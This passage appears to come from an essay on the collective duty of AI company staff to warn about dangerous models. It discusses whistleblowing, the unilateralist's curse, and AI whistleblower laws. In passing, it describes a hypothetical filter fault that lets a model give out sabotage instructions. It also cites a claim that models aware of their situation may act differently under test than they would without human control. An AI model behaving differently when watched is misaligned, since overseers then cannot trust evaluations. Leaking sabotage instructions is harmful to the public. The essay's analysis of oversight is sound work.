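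He therefore told the people in the chat little that they didn't know, but he also let many people outside it know. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that people viewed his posts more than 100 million times. Within days, two researchers who lead teams at Anthropic had publicly confirmed some of what he said, and staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had voiced fears under their own names. Connor Leahy, who works for a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told the Times that there was now "a bit of a dam break" after people had kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist.

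This looks much like Granovetter's model, with Coxon as the person whose threshold was 0, but some of the staff who spoke after him might have spoken that week anyway. They had also lived through the attack on Hugging Face, and more than a thousand people had already signed the July letter. To show that Coxon started a chain, we would need to know whether each of these staff had been waiting for somebody else to go first.

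According to the longer version of the Times article in The Irish Times, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed the risks in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Two interviewees described jokes about having signed too many open letters, and joined too many private chats, to keep track of. Unlike strangers on a train, these staff already have ways to contact one another. If several of them knew of the same danger, they could probably find one another within a day or two, so on Pinkert's account they might well have a joint duty even before they started to organise.

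### From chats to an organisation

Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The Irish Times reports that its aims include stronger safeguards and helping workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged those who kept their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage.

People who openly share such an aim are also a coalition in Collins's sense, and they could turn themselves into a group agent. For the twelve, the Coalition's ability to put a worried tester in touch with the right people matters more than whether it has become a group agent.

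Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a commentary from the autumn, describes the Coalition as supporting interested employees and looking into other ways of organising. It proposes that staff at OpenAI could refuse to build a type of model that is harder to monitor, and ask staff at Anthropic whether they would strike if their company built it instead. If both groups agreed, neither company would need to fear the other getting ahead. This is the tester's "I'll go if you will" on a larger scale, and it would need much more communication than the July letter did. Each group would have to know what the other had promised, believe the promise, and be able to find out if somebody broke it. The commentary acknowledges that the plan might be borderline legal.

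By the end of November, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believed that their companies could not safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) adds that Amodei confirmed some of this reporting, and that Anthropic had postponed releases and delayed an early stage of training its next model by six weeks. These staff were worried about particular models, so they resemble the twelve more than the signatories of the July letter do. But Axios doesn't name the models or say what is wrong with them, so its readers could do little to protect themselves.

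It is hard to tell how much the staff achieved. Nolan writes that the companies' earlier pauses in training were partly a response to growing concern, but both companies also had recent incidents to investigate. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for stricter rules on 30 November and pointed to their own pauses. Axios found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject. *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (Wiblin) argues that companies respond to objections from staff, partly because they fear losing employees. If so, employees who can communicate with one another are better able to press for a delay than their numbers alone suggest.

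All this communication may help least with a fault like the one in the filter. Staff at different companies can discuss the general danger freely because they all know about it already. A tester who wants their help with a secret fault has to tell them what it is, which may breach confidentiality. She could ask in general terms how they would handle a serious fault that their managers had ignored, and learn whom to approach and which regulator replies. But she still needs evidence from her own colleagues, the contractors and the two researchers, and the researchers may not belong to any of the chats.

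## How clear the risk must be, and to whom

Even if the tester reaches her colleagues, the contractors and the two researchers, they could doubt that the fault is serious, or agree that it is but not know what to do about it. The passers-by at the burning car had neither problem, because they could see the man and the flames and could tell when he was free.

Schwenkenbecher thinks that a joint duty requires this sort of clarity, because people can have a duty to help only when it is fairly obvious what they must do. She calls the condition epistemic simplicity, and it has four parts:

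- It is clear what needs to be done.
- It is clear what each person needs to do.
- It is clear when the goal has been achieved.
- There seems to be a good chance of achieving it.

On day one the twelve meet almost none of these conditions. An engineer may think a patch to the filter is enough, while a tester thinks the release must wait. A researcher may not realise that evidence about long conversations is worth sharing. Nobody knows how the regulator will respond. Even after a week of discussion, it may be hard to say when they have finished. If the company says it has fixed the filter, the contractors can't be sure that it works without repeating their tests on a version they may not have.

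Taken strictly, the condition would excuse almost everyone who knows of a danger in a complicated product. But the twelve can simplify their situation by replacing "make the model safe", which has no obvious end, with a smaller goal, such as getting the test results by Friday to the official who can order a delay. Schwenkenbecher also suspects that joint duties are much less stringent outside emergencies. The ten days before a release fall between an emergency and an ordinary situation, since nobody is in danger yet but little time remains to prevent the danger.

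Schwenkenbecher recalls that when Jane fell off her horse, a passing cyclist helped the paramedics carry the stretcher up an embankment. He had no prior connection with any of them, but he saw how he could be useful. The two researchers may be just as willing to help, but they can't see what the others are trying to do.

### What can be unclear

An employee who thinks the situation is too unclear to act on may be unsure whether the danger is real, whether her colleagues see it, or whether anything she could do would help, and each of these doubts needs a different remedy.

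A staff member who doubts that the danger is real can run another test. A colleague who has never considered that the model might give out working sabotage instructions won't think to test for it, so somebody has to tell him. How many people must be convinced depends on how many the warning needs. If the regulator wants one recording and three testers each have one, only one of them must be convinced, but if it wants statements from two researchers, both must be.

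Employees who all see the same risk can still doubt that their colleagues see it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately hold the same opinion but each thinks the others disagree because they all behave alike. Six employees who are quietly preparing the release could each look at the other five and conclude that the others think the fault is minor. An employee in this position has started to wonder whether there is anything to report, which is different from hoping that somebody else will report the fault.

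Schwenkenbecher describes two studies of this by the psychologists Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim. Students who believed in climate change were less willing to discuss it if they wrongly thought that their fellow students disagreed, and more willing once they learned what the others thought. The correction worked only if it was about the people they would be talking to. So a survey showing that AI researchers in general are worried might not make the six employees much more willing to discuss the risk, but a show of hands in their own chat could.

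The twelve might also agree about the danger and know that they agree, but have no idea what would help. Held would say they are then not responsible for failing to act, though they may be responsible for failing to organise. The philosopher Michael Doan objects that conditions like hers let people use uncertainty to justify doing nothing. According to Schwenkenbecher, Doan thinks people without a clear solution share a responsibility to look for one together. Schwenkenbecher agrees that people usually produce knowledge jointly, but doubts that they should always keep investigating when they already have an acceptable solution.

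Both have a point. A manager who wants the release to go ahead could ask for one more test every day until the release happens. The twelve can protect themselves by agreeing beforehand what result would settle the matter, and what they will do if they don't have it by day seven.

### A faulty filter and a fear about the future

Many AI staff worry about something much less specific than a filter. Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, he wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10 per cent. But he thought the risk from present models was low, according to Financial Express (2026). He worried that self-improving systems could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for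 aligning such a system.

These statements are consistent, but they lead to different duties. The filter belongs to one model with a release date, anyone can test it, and an official could order a delay. The systems Hubinger fears don't exist yet, so nobody can test them, and slowing their development might take several governments.

The main difference is that staff who share Hubinger's fear lack a clear task, not that the risk is too improbable to act on. A one-in-ten chance of human extinction is certainly a reason to do something. But under Schwenkenbecher's conditions, they probably have no joint duty to prevent the catastrophe, because they can't tell what each of them would have to do or when they would have succeeded. They might have a joint duty to do something more limited, such as pressing for outside tests of new models. Repeating the warning would add little, since Hubinger has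 already published it.

Insiders also disagree about how large the risk is. Ghaffary reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, and Elon Musk the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20 per cent. We can't average these with Hubinger's figure, because "really badly" needn't mean extinction and only Hubinger's has a ten-year limit. Coxon claimed that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic had. Others dismiss such predictions as marketing, and an official who hears only the numbers has little to act on.

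People who have studied the same documents can disagree as well. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development as very low. METR, which evaluates AI models, saw some of the company's non-public material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had not adequately supported its rating. METR could criticise Anthropic's argument in this way without thinking that the risk was high.

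A low overall rating can also coexist with a serious fault. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's next report, says that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous content. An employee who knows about such a gap shouldn't be reassured by a low rating if the people who set it were unaware of the gap.

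More testing may not make the danger of future systems clearer. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that tests will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave without human control. If he is right, staff who wait for conclusive tests may never get them. The twelve don't have this excuse, because a test of the filter gives a clear result.

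### Finding out together

Sometimes the danger is unclear because each person has only part of the evidence. For example, the employees may know only about the filter, the contractors only about the instructions, and the researchers only about the long conversations.

Schwenkenbecher argues that if people can have a collective duty to act, they can also have a collective duty to find things out. The philosopher Gideon Rosen describes duties of this sort as duties to do particular things, such as asking questions, taking notes and seeking advice. Schwenkenbecher adds that these duties concern other people's beliefs as well as one's own. Suppose it takes two passers-by to save a drowning child. It would be very strange for one to say she did nothing because she thought the other hadn't noticed the child, since she should have told him.

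Sharing evidence can change people's conclusions dramatically. Suppose the twelve start with a 1 per cent chance that the model is seriously dangerous. An employee, a contractor and a researcher each see a different warning sign, and each sign is ten times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it isn't. If the signs are otherwise independent, each multiplies the odds by ten:

- One sign changes the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9 per cent.
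- Two signs make the odds 100:99, or about 50 per cent.
- Three signs make them 1000:99, or about 91 per cent.

Each of the three would be right to think the model is probably safe, and if they voted, they would unanimously call it safe. If they compared what they had seen, they would conclude it was probably dangerous. They should therefore share their evidence before they vote.

A duty to pool evidence comes before any duty to warn when nobody could suspect the danger from their own evidence alone. But a contractor whose own evidence already justifies a call to the regulator doesn't have to find the researchers first. Her call may even be the best way to pool the evidence, if the regulator can combine it with what the others send.

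Deciding who should start is harder. An employee who thinks she has found a minor bug has no reason to look for contractors, or to believe that she shares a duty with them. So people need a routine, such as logging every odd result in a place where somebody reads them all, and not just a request to share whatever seems important. The company is best placed to set this up, and Schwenkenbecher notes that organisations often make such duties an explicit part of people's jobs. This routine will leave out the two researchers unless the company or a regulator also invites reports from the public.

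Schwenkenbecher doesn't say when people should stop inquiring and act on the evidence they have. A reasonable rule for the twelve is that another day of inquiry is worthwhile if the result could change what they do and they would still have time to act. Repeating a test on day two easily meets this standard, but repeating it on day nine probably doesn't.

### The unilateralist's curse

Besides staying silent about a real danger, people can raise a false alarm or make a real danger worse by disclosing it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

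The name comes from the "winner's curse" at auctions. The winner is the person who valued the item most highly and so, as Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, may have paid too much. Similarly, if any member of a group can disclose a secret, the member with the most favourable view of disclosure decides for everyone. If each of the twelve has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that they should disclose it, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one will make this mistake, the same as for the twelve reviewers who might wrongly report a harmless user.

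Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The group's average opinion may be very good, but the average opinion isn't what decides.

The problem also affects refusals. If any one of three testers can block a release, and each has a 5 per cent chance of blocking a safe one, the chance of an unnecessary delay is 14 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. People can do this by sharing their evidence, adjusting their own judgement, or leaving the decision to the group or an institution.

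A person can adjust her judgement without contacting the others. A contractor who wants to publish can suppose that the other eleven have similar evidence and have all decided against publishing. If she would still think it right to publish, she can go ahead. In one version of the model, both the true value of acting and people's errors in judging it have a standard deviation of 1. One person alone should act whenever the value looks positive. With two people, each should act only if it looks higher than 0.54, and with four, only if it looks higher than 1.

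But the contractor would be treating the others' silence as a judgement that publication is unwise. In Darley and Latané's experiment, many of the students who failed to report the seizure were visibly worried about it. If the employees are silent because they fear for their jobs, or because each is waiting for another to speak, she can infer very little about the danger from their silence. Bostrom and colleagues accept that conformity can make matters worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone, and staff with confidentiality agreements and jobs to lose may well be that reluctant. The contractor can't tell why the others are silent without asking them.

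Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so if he had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, stresses Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history may not support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that a vote could include people outside the group.

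The second answer matters for the twelve because the people who drink the water have no vote among them. Staff who have resigned over a danger may not have a vote either, which would leave the decision to those who were less worried.

### The price of requiring agreement

Suppose the twelve agree that nobody will disclose anything unless at least three of them independently think they should. If the model is harmless, this cuts the chance of a false warning from 46 per cent to 2 per cent.

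Now suppose the model is dangerous but the danger is hard to see, so each person has only a 20 per cent chance of recognising it. If one person is enough to trigger a warning, the twelve will fail to warn anyone only when nobody recognises the danger, which happens 7 per cent of the time. If three must agree, they will fail 56 per cent of the time.

| People who must agree | False warning if the model is harmless | No warning if it is dangerous |
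|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 7% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% |
| 3 | 2% | 56% |
| 7 (a majority) | under 0.1% | over 99% |

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a majority vote does well because people are equally likely to err in either direction, so most of them are usually right. Here most people miss the danger, so a majority vote does very badly. A company faces a similar trade-off when it sets a threshold for reporting users to the police, as OpenAI had done before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

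Which rule is better depends on how often suspicions are correct and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that one suspicion in ten is correct, that a missed warning does harm M and that a false one does harm F. Letting one person decide is then better than requiring three if

0.1 × (0.56 − 0.07) × M > 0.9 × (0.46 − 0.02) × F,

which is true if M is more than about eight times F. For a fault that could help somebody sabotage a water treatment plant, it could easily be.

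The stricter rule has some advantage for the recipient. On the same assumptions, only 18 per cent of the warnings a regulator received under the one-person rule would be correct, compared with 71 per cent under the three-person rule. A regulator with few staff might reasonably read warnings sent under the three-person rule first.

The twelve can use different rules for different actions, though. One worried person should be enough to start an inquiry, since asking colleagues to repeat a test takes little effort even if the worry is mistaken. They can demand more agreement before anyone does something irreversible.

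### When colleagues make the same mistake

These figures hold only if the twelve make their mistakes independently, which colleagues often don't. Suppose the six employees always agree with one another, as do the four contractors and the two researchers, but the three groups judge independently. Then there are in effect only three judges. At the extreme, all twelve might judge alike.

| | False warning, one enough | No warning, one enough | False warning, three must agree | No warning, three must agree |
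|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve independent judgements | 46% | 7% | 2% | 56% |
| One judgement for each group | 14% | 51% | 10% | 64% |
| One judgement for all twelve | 5% | 80% | 5% | 80% |

The unilateralist's curse is much weaker when people share the same mistakes, because there are fewer separate chances for somebody to be wrongly alarmed. But it is also much more likely that they will all miss a real danger. This is a reason to worry when a whole team thinks a model is safe because of one test.

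The three-person rule also gives less protection against false warnings than it seemed to. When each group judges alike, the chance of a false warning rises from 2 to 10 per cent, because one misleading test can persuade all six employees. An employee who wants to check her judgment would therefore learn more from one contractor who has tested the model separately than from five more people in the chat. It would also help if everyone wrote down their opinion before reading anyone else's.

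### A regulator or a newspaper

The curse is much less serious for a confidential report than for publication. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse is worse when an act can't be undone. A tester who wrongly tells a regulator that the filter fails may waste a day of an official's time. If she tells a newspaper, she can't take the story back, and the company may lose customers over a fault that doesn't exist.

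Publishing can do harm even when the tester is right about the fault, because an article that explains how to get past the filter could help the people she is worried about. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. The staff thought nuclear secrecy kept the public from scrutinising policy, and that this harm outweighed the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Anyone who is sure a dangerous fault is real still has to judge whether the benefit of publishing it outweighs the risk.

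A regulator also provides a second check. Suppose any one of the twelve may report the fault, and the regulator tests the filter before ordering a delay. If it wrongly upholds one false alarm in ten, the chance of an unnecessary delay falls from 46 per cent to about 5 per cent. If it correctly upholds nine real warnings in ten, the chance that nobody stops a dangerous release is about 16 per cent, compared with 56 per cent under the three-person rule, though unnecessary delays are slightly more likely than under that rule. It is usually better to let one worried person report and have somebody competent check than to make her find two others who agree.

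This depends on a regulator that can test the model and is willing to act. A regulator that ignores every report raises no false alarms but protects no one. Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to existing institutions where that would prevent the curse, but they warn that institutions can be biased.

So one person with good reason to suspect a serious fault can justifiably report it in confidence, even if she is far from certain. De George's demand for evidence that would convince an impartial observer is more reasonable for going public, and agreement from someone who has tested the model separately would help to meet it. If the regulator has done nothing by day eight, a tester with that support has a much stronger case for publishing, provided she leaves out how to make the filter fail.

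## How much such a duty can demand

A tester who publishes on day eight may lose her job and perhaps most of her savings. Whether she ought to publish anyway depends on how much a duty to warn can require her to give up.

According to Robert Goodin's principle, as Schwenkenbecher reports it, morality can rightly demand larger sacrifices when the moral gains are larger, but it excuses anyone who would have to give up something of "disproportionate moral worth". For example, a tester could hardly refuse to lose a bonus to keep a city's water safe, but she would not have to lose her home to stop a chatbot from giving out the wrong train times.

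The principle doesn't specify how large a gain must be to justify a given loss, and the gain is often uncertain. If the tester thinks her recording has a one in ten chance of stopping the release, she should presumably weigh her loss against a tenth of the gain. So anything that makes a warning more likely to work, such as a contractor's logs, increases how much the duty to warn can demand.

### Twelve people with 200,000 dollars each to lose

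If several people would suffer losses by helping, Schwenkenbecher suggests comparing each person's loss with the gain separately, rather than adding the losses together first.

Suppose that a warning needs all twelve people, and that each would lose 200,000 dollars by giving it. The fault isn't dangerous, but it would cost the company's customers a million dollars. Together the twelve would lose 2.4 million dollars to save other people one million, even though each person's loss, at a fifth of the gain, doesn't look disproportionate. They would do better to keep quiet and cover the customers' losses themselves, at about 83,000 dollars each.

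The separate method goes wrong here because it compares each person's loss with the whole gain, and so counts the gain twelve times. We could instead compare each person's loss, c, with her share of the gain, G/n, where G is the whole gain and n is the number of people. But c is less than G/n exactly when nc is less than G, so this is equivalent to adding up the losses and comparing the total with the gain.

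Adding up the burdens on different people gives the wrong result in other cases. Imagine that a thousand people each have to give up an evening to search a forest for a lost child. Their evenings add up to nearly three years. One person might reasonably object to giving up every evening for that long, but each searcher gives up only one, and none of them can complain that this is too much.

Both calculations are useful. The twelve can use the total to judge whether the warning is worth giving at all, and each person's own loss to judge whether giving it would demand too much of anybody. Schwenkenbecher's rule is about each person's loss. If the fault could lead to several people being poisoned, 2.4 million dollars is not too high a price for the group, and the remaining question is whether each of the twelve can bear to lose 200,000.

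The twelve should do the first calculation before anyone acts. Once eleven of them have lost their money and can't get it back, the twelfth can save the customers a million dollars by losing 200,000, so she has a good reason to complete the plan even though none of them should have started it.

Losing 200,000 dollars might give a senior engineer a bad year but ruin a contractor. On Schwenkenbecher's rule, a joint duty demands too much if even one person whose help is necessary would have to make a disproportionate sacrifice. If there are more helpers than necessary, someone facing such a sacrifice can drop out. Three testers have a recording, so one who is supporting a sick parent can leave it to the other two. But if only one contractor has the logs, and sending them would ruin her, the rule implies that the twelve have no joint duty to warn, even if the other eleven would lose almost nothing.

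That excuses the eleven too easily, because they could share her loss. If they covered all of it, each would pay about 18,000 dollars. Schwenkenbecher thinks people may have to make joint action possible when it isn't yet. A small extension of that view is that they may also have to make it affordable, for example by paying for the contractor's lawyer.

### Who does which part

Even if the twelve know that they jointly owe a warning, they may not know who should send it. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, argues that a collective duty hardly ever settles what each member should do. If someone asks what she ought to do about climate change, "we ought to stop it" doesn't answer her question about her own part.

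Schulz compares the problem to sharing a birthday cake. Ten guests may together have a claim to the whole cake, but it doesn't follow that each should get a tenth of it. Dividing the cake requires a further principle, which he calls a distributive scheme, such as giving everyone an equal slice or giving the hungriest the most. In his main example, a student society ought to organise a protest. This requires getting permission from the authorities, running the publicity and painting a banner, but the duty to hold the protest doesn't settle who should do each task.

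In the case of the twelve, some tasks can't move. Only the contractors have logs, and only the researchers know how people use the preview. But any of the three testers could send the recording, and almost anyone could sign the covering letter or talk to a journalist, which are probably the most dangerous jobs. The group could share these out in several ways:

- By lot, which treats everyone alike and is quick.
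- By who has least to lose, which would make one of the researchers the public face of the warning.
- By how much each person contributed to the danger, which would put the employees who built the product first.
- By job, which would leave it to the senior tester.

The person with the least to lose seems the best choice for the covering letter, since this keeps the total loss down and makes a disproportionate sacrifice less likely. It could be unfair if the same cautious people with large mortgages were spared every time, but those who are spared can make up for it with money or less risky work.

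Schulz complains that philosophers have neglected this problem. He says Collins requires the members of an organised group to help it settle on a set of roles that would achieve its aim, but doesn't say which of the possible sets is right. Schwenkenbecher raises the question and sets it aside, because an unjust division of burdens need not cancel the duty. She allows that someone may cut her contribution to a colleague's leaving present if the others are paying less than their share, but thinks this is harder to defend when a life depends on the contribution. Schulz agrees about emergencies but denies that they are the typical case. The twelve can reasonably spend an hour of day two arguing about who should sign, but on day nine one of them should sign without further argument.

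Organisations usually settle in advance who does what. In another of Schulz's examples, a swimmer is drowning and there is a lifeboat nearby. The lifeboat's crew would already know where to sit, while bystanders would have to work it out on the beach. This is one more advantage of leaving a warning to the company, provided the company intends to give it.

### When some people won't do their share

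Suppose that six of the ten employees and contractors must stop work to halt the release, and that each of the six would lose 30,000 dollars in pay. All ten agree to share the loss, so each owes 18,000. Then four of them back out and will neither stop work nor pay. The other six can still halt the release, but each would now lose 30,000 dollars. Does each of them owe the extra 12,000?

The philosopher Liam Murphy is the best-known defender of the view that nobody has to make up for other people's failure to help. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, he treats helping others as a shared project. Nobody has to sacrifice more for it than she would if everyone did their part, because it would be unfair to add to her burden when others fail to do theirs. On this view, each of the six owes at most 18,000 dollars. Since none of them can stop work at that cost, they may let the release go ahead.

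The obvious reply is that this punishes the wrong people. The six have a good complaint against the four who backed out, but not against the people who drink the water. If only six people at the company had ever been able to stop the release, and the danger was serious enough, each of them would have owed the full 30,000. It would be strange if hiring four more people who turned out to be unwilling reduced what the six owed to the public. The six can cover the missing share now and ask the four to pay them back afterwards.

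Murphy's view is more attractive when the burden recurs. If the same six people cover for the same four at every release, the four will learn that they never need to do anything, and the six will eventually have given up far more than anyone should. For a single release, the case for taking up the slack is stronger. Goodin's limit still applies, so the six don't have to ruin themselves.

Murphy's limit also applies only to duties to benefit people. An engineer whose code is in the model may have a duty not to take part in harming anyone, and that duty stays the same even if her colleagues ignore theirs.

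If five of the ten back out instead of four, the remaining five are too few, because six people must stop work. All ten may then seem to be excused, like the twelve frightened people. Goodin answers, much as Aas does, that each of them still owes a conditional commitment to stop work if enough others will, so nobody who would have kept working anyway can use the others' unwillingness as an excuse. This commitment costs very little money, since nobody has to stop work until six are willing.

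### Daniel Kokotajlo and the right to warn

Until 2024, one of the largest costs of criticising OpenAI was hidden in the papers people signed when they left. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports people with concerns about AI companies, describes how this became public.

Kokotajlo had worked for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mainly on forecasting. In April 2024 he announced on LessWrong, an internet forum, that he had resigned. On 11 May he added that he had not signed the company's non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise it. By refusing, he risked losing his vested equity, the company shares he had already earned. He estimated that they made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and news outlets estimated their value at 1.7 to 2 million dollars.

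Six days later, the journalist Kelsey Piper published an investigation in Vox. The exit agreements forbade people ever to criticise OpenAI or to mention that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose vested equity, which seems to have been common practice since 2017. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication. The next day Sam Altman wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision, but Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including him, had approved it.

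Kokotajlo seems to have risked more than duty required. He wrote at the time that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing secrets, so he was paying only for the freedom to give opinions. By Goodin's principle, no one can be required to give up most of what his family owns for such an uncertain gain.

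The secrecy clause also kept former employees from coordinating. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements. Each had to decide alone, and those who signed couldn't tell the next person what to expect. If fifty departing employees had known about one another and refused together, OpenAI would have found it much harder to take their shares. But one refusal was enough to make the terms public, and after that everyone could criticise the company at less risk.

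On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed by Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented them without charge. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

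- not to make or enforce agreements that prevent people from criticising the company over risks;
- to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation;
- to support open criticism, as long as trade secrets are protected;
- not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

The signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists.

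Six of the thirteen signatories did not give their names. Five of the thirteen still worked for one of the two companies, and all of them except Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind were anonymous. The July 2026 letter, by contrast, had the support of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. Anthropic also stopped using similar terms. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had published a policy that explains how staff can raise concerns and forbids retaliation. AIWI doubts that staff could enforce it in court.

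Whistleblowers from OpenAI also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the agreements broke federal law. It is not publicly known whether the commission acted on the complaint.

Other companies have been slower. AIWI cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, that scores companies out of ten for stating clearly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent staff from reporting safety problems. In January 2026 Anthropic scored 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored 0. A score of 0 means only that a company has made no public statement, but employees who aren't sure whether they may report a problem will probably assume they can't.

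The named signatories have mostly done well. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. William Saunders, who testified to the Senate in September 2024, and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic. Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton each run a research organisation. So speaking out need not end a career in AI, at least for people whose skills are in demand and who raise general concerns. These cases are weaker evidence of what would happen to a contractor who breaks a confidentiality agreement to reveal a particular fault.

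For some staff, losing a job means losing more than income. A foreign engineer in the United States on an employer-sponsored H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. Two colleagues who are equally likely to be dismissed may therefore have very different things to lose.

Outside researchers have no job at the company to lose, but they can lose access to its model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) notes that companies' terms of service often forbid independent safety research, so researchers who report a fault risk a ban or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour, a legal protection for good-faith safety research similar to what computer security researchers already have.

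### How common is retaliation?

The public evidence about AI companies is mostly individual cases, which are hard to interpret. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections.

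Outsiders and most of her former colleagues can't tell who is right, and that may be enough to discourage those colleagues from objecting. A tester may keep quiet just because she thinks that the company might punish her for objecting and that she couldn't prove it afterwards.

Counting cases of retaliation would also understate the problem, because people who keep quiet out of fear never suffer it. The four anonymous OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter are better evidence of fear than of punishment. They wanted to speak but thought it unsafe to use their names, even though the company had promised a few weeks earlier not to take anyone's shares.

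### The law in December 2026

The laws that might protect the twelve differ in whom they cover and in how serious a danger has to be.

| | Status | Contractors | Outside researchers | What a report must be about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
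| The EU's whistleblower directive, applied to its AI Act | Due to cover the AI Act from August 2026 | Covered | Doubtful, unless they work with the company | A breach of the AI Act |
| New York's labour law, alongside the RAISE Act | Labour law in force; RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 | Individual contractors covered | Not covered | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a breach of the law |
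| The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed | Covered, though accounts differ | Not covered | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, a breach of federal law, or a security weakness |

California's SB 53 has the highest threshold. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The law also lists qualifying incidents, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons, so sabotage of a water plant might not count. The act covers employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The three testers fit that description, but the three people who build the product probably don't and would have to rely on California's general protection for people who report illegal conduct.

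The act protects reports to managers, the state's attorney general and federal authorities, but not reports to newspapers or water utilities. So it makes escalating safer than warning. AIWI praises it for requiring only that an employee's belief be reasonable, and for shifting the burden of proof, which makes it easier for employees to win a case.

The European rules cover many more people, including contractors and the staff of suppliers, but they protect reports of breaches of the law, not reports of danger alone. A tester in Europe would need reasonable grounds to think that releasing the model broke the AI Act, which requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. She might then even be protected if she went public, since the directive covers public disclosure when an earlier report has had no proper response or the danger to the public is imminent.

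New York's RAISE Act mostly concerns what AI developers must publish and report. Staff there rely mainly on the state's labour law for protection, which Sayidali and colleagues single out because most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. It fits the filter case best, because a tester need only reasonably believe that the fault is a substantial and specific danger to the public. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity, which helps those who would rather stop work than report the danger.

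Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It would set a single nationwide test of danger, bar companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration, and let a whistleblower who wins recover double her lost pay. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists independent contractors among the people the bill covers. Sayidali and colleagues suggest that only a later version, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill, covers contractors.

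Neither version had become law by early December. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September. The defence bill stalled in the Senate in July, when a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still negotiating what to attach to the defence bill. If neither version passes before the new Congress meets in January, someone will have to reintroduce the protections.

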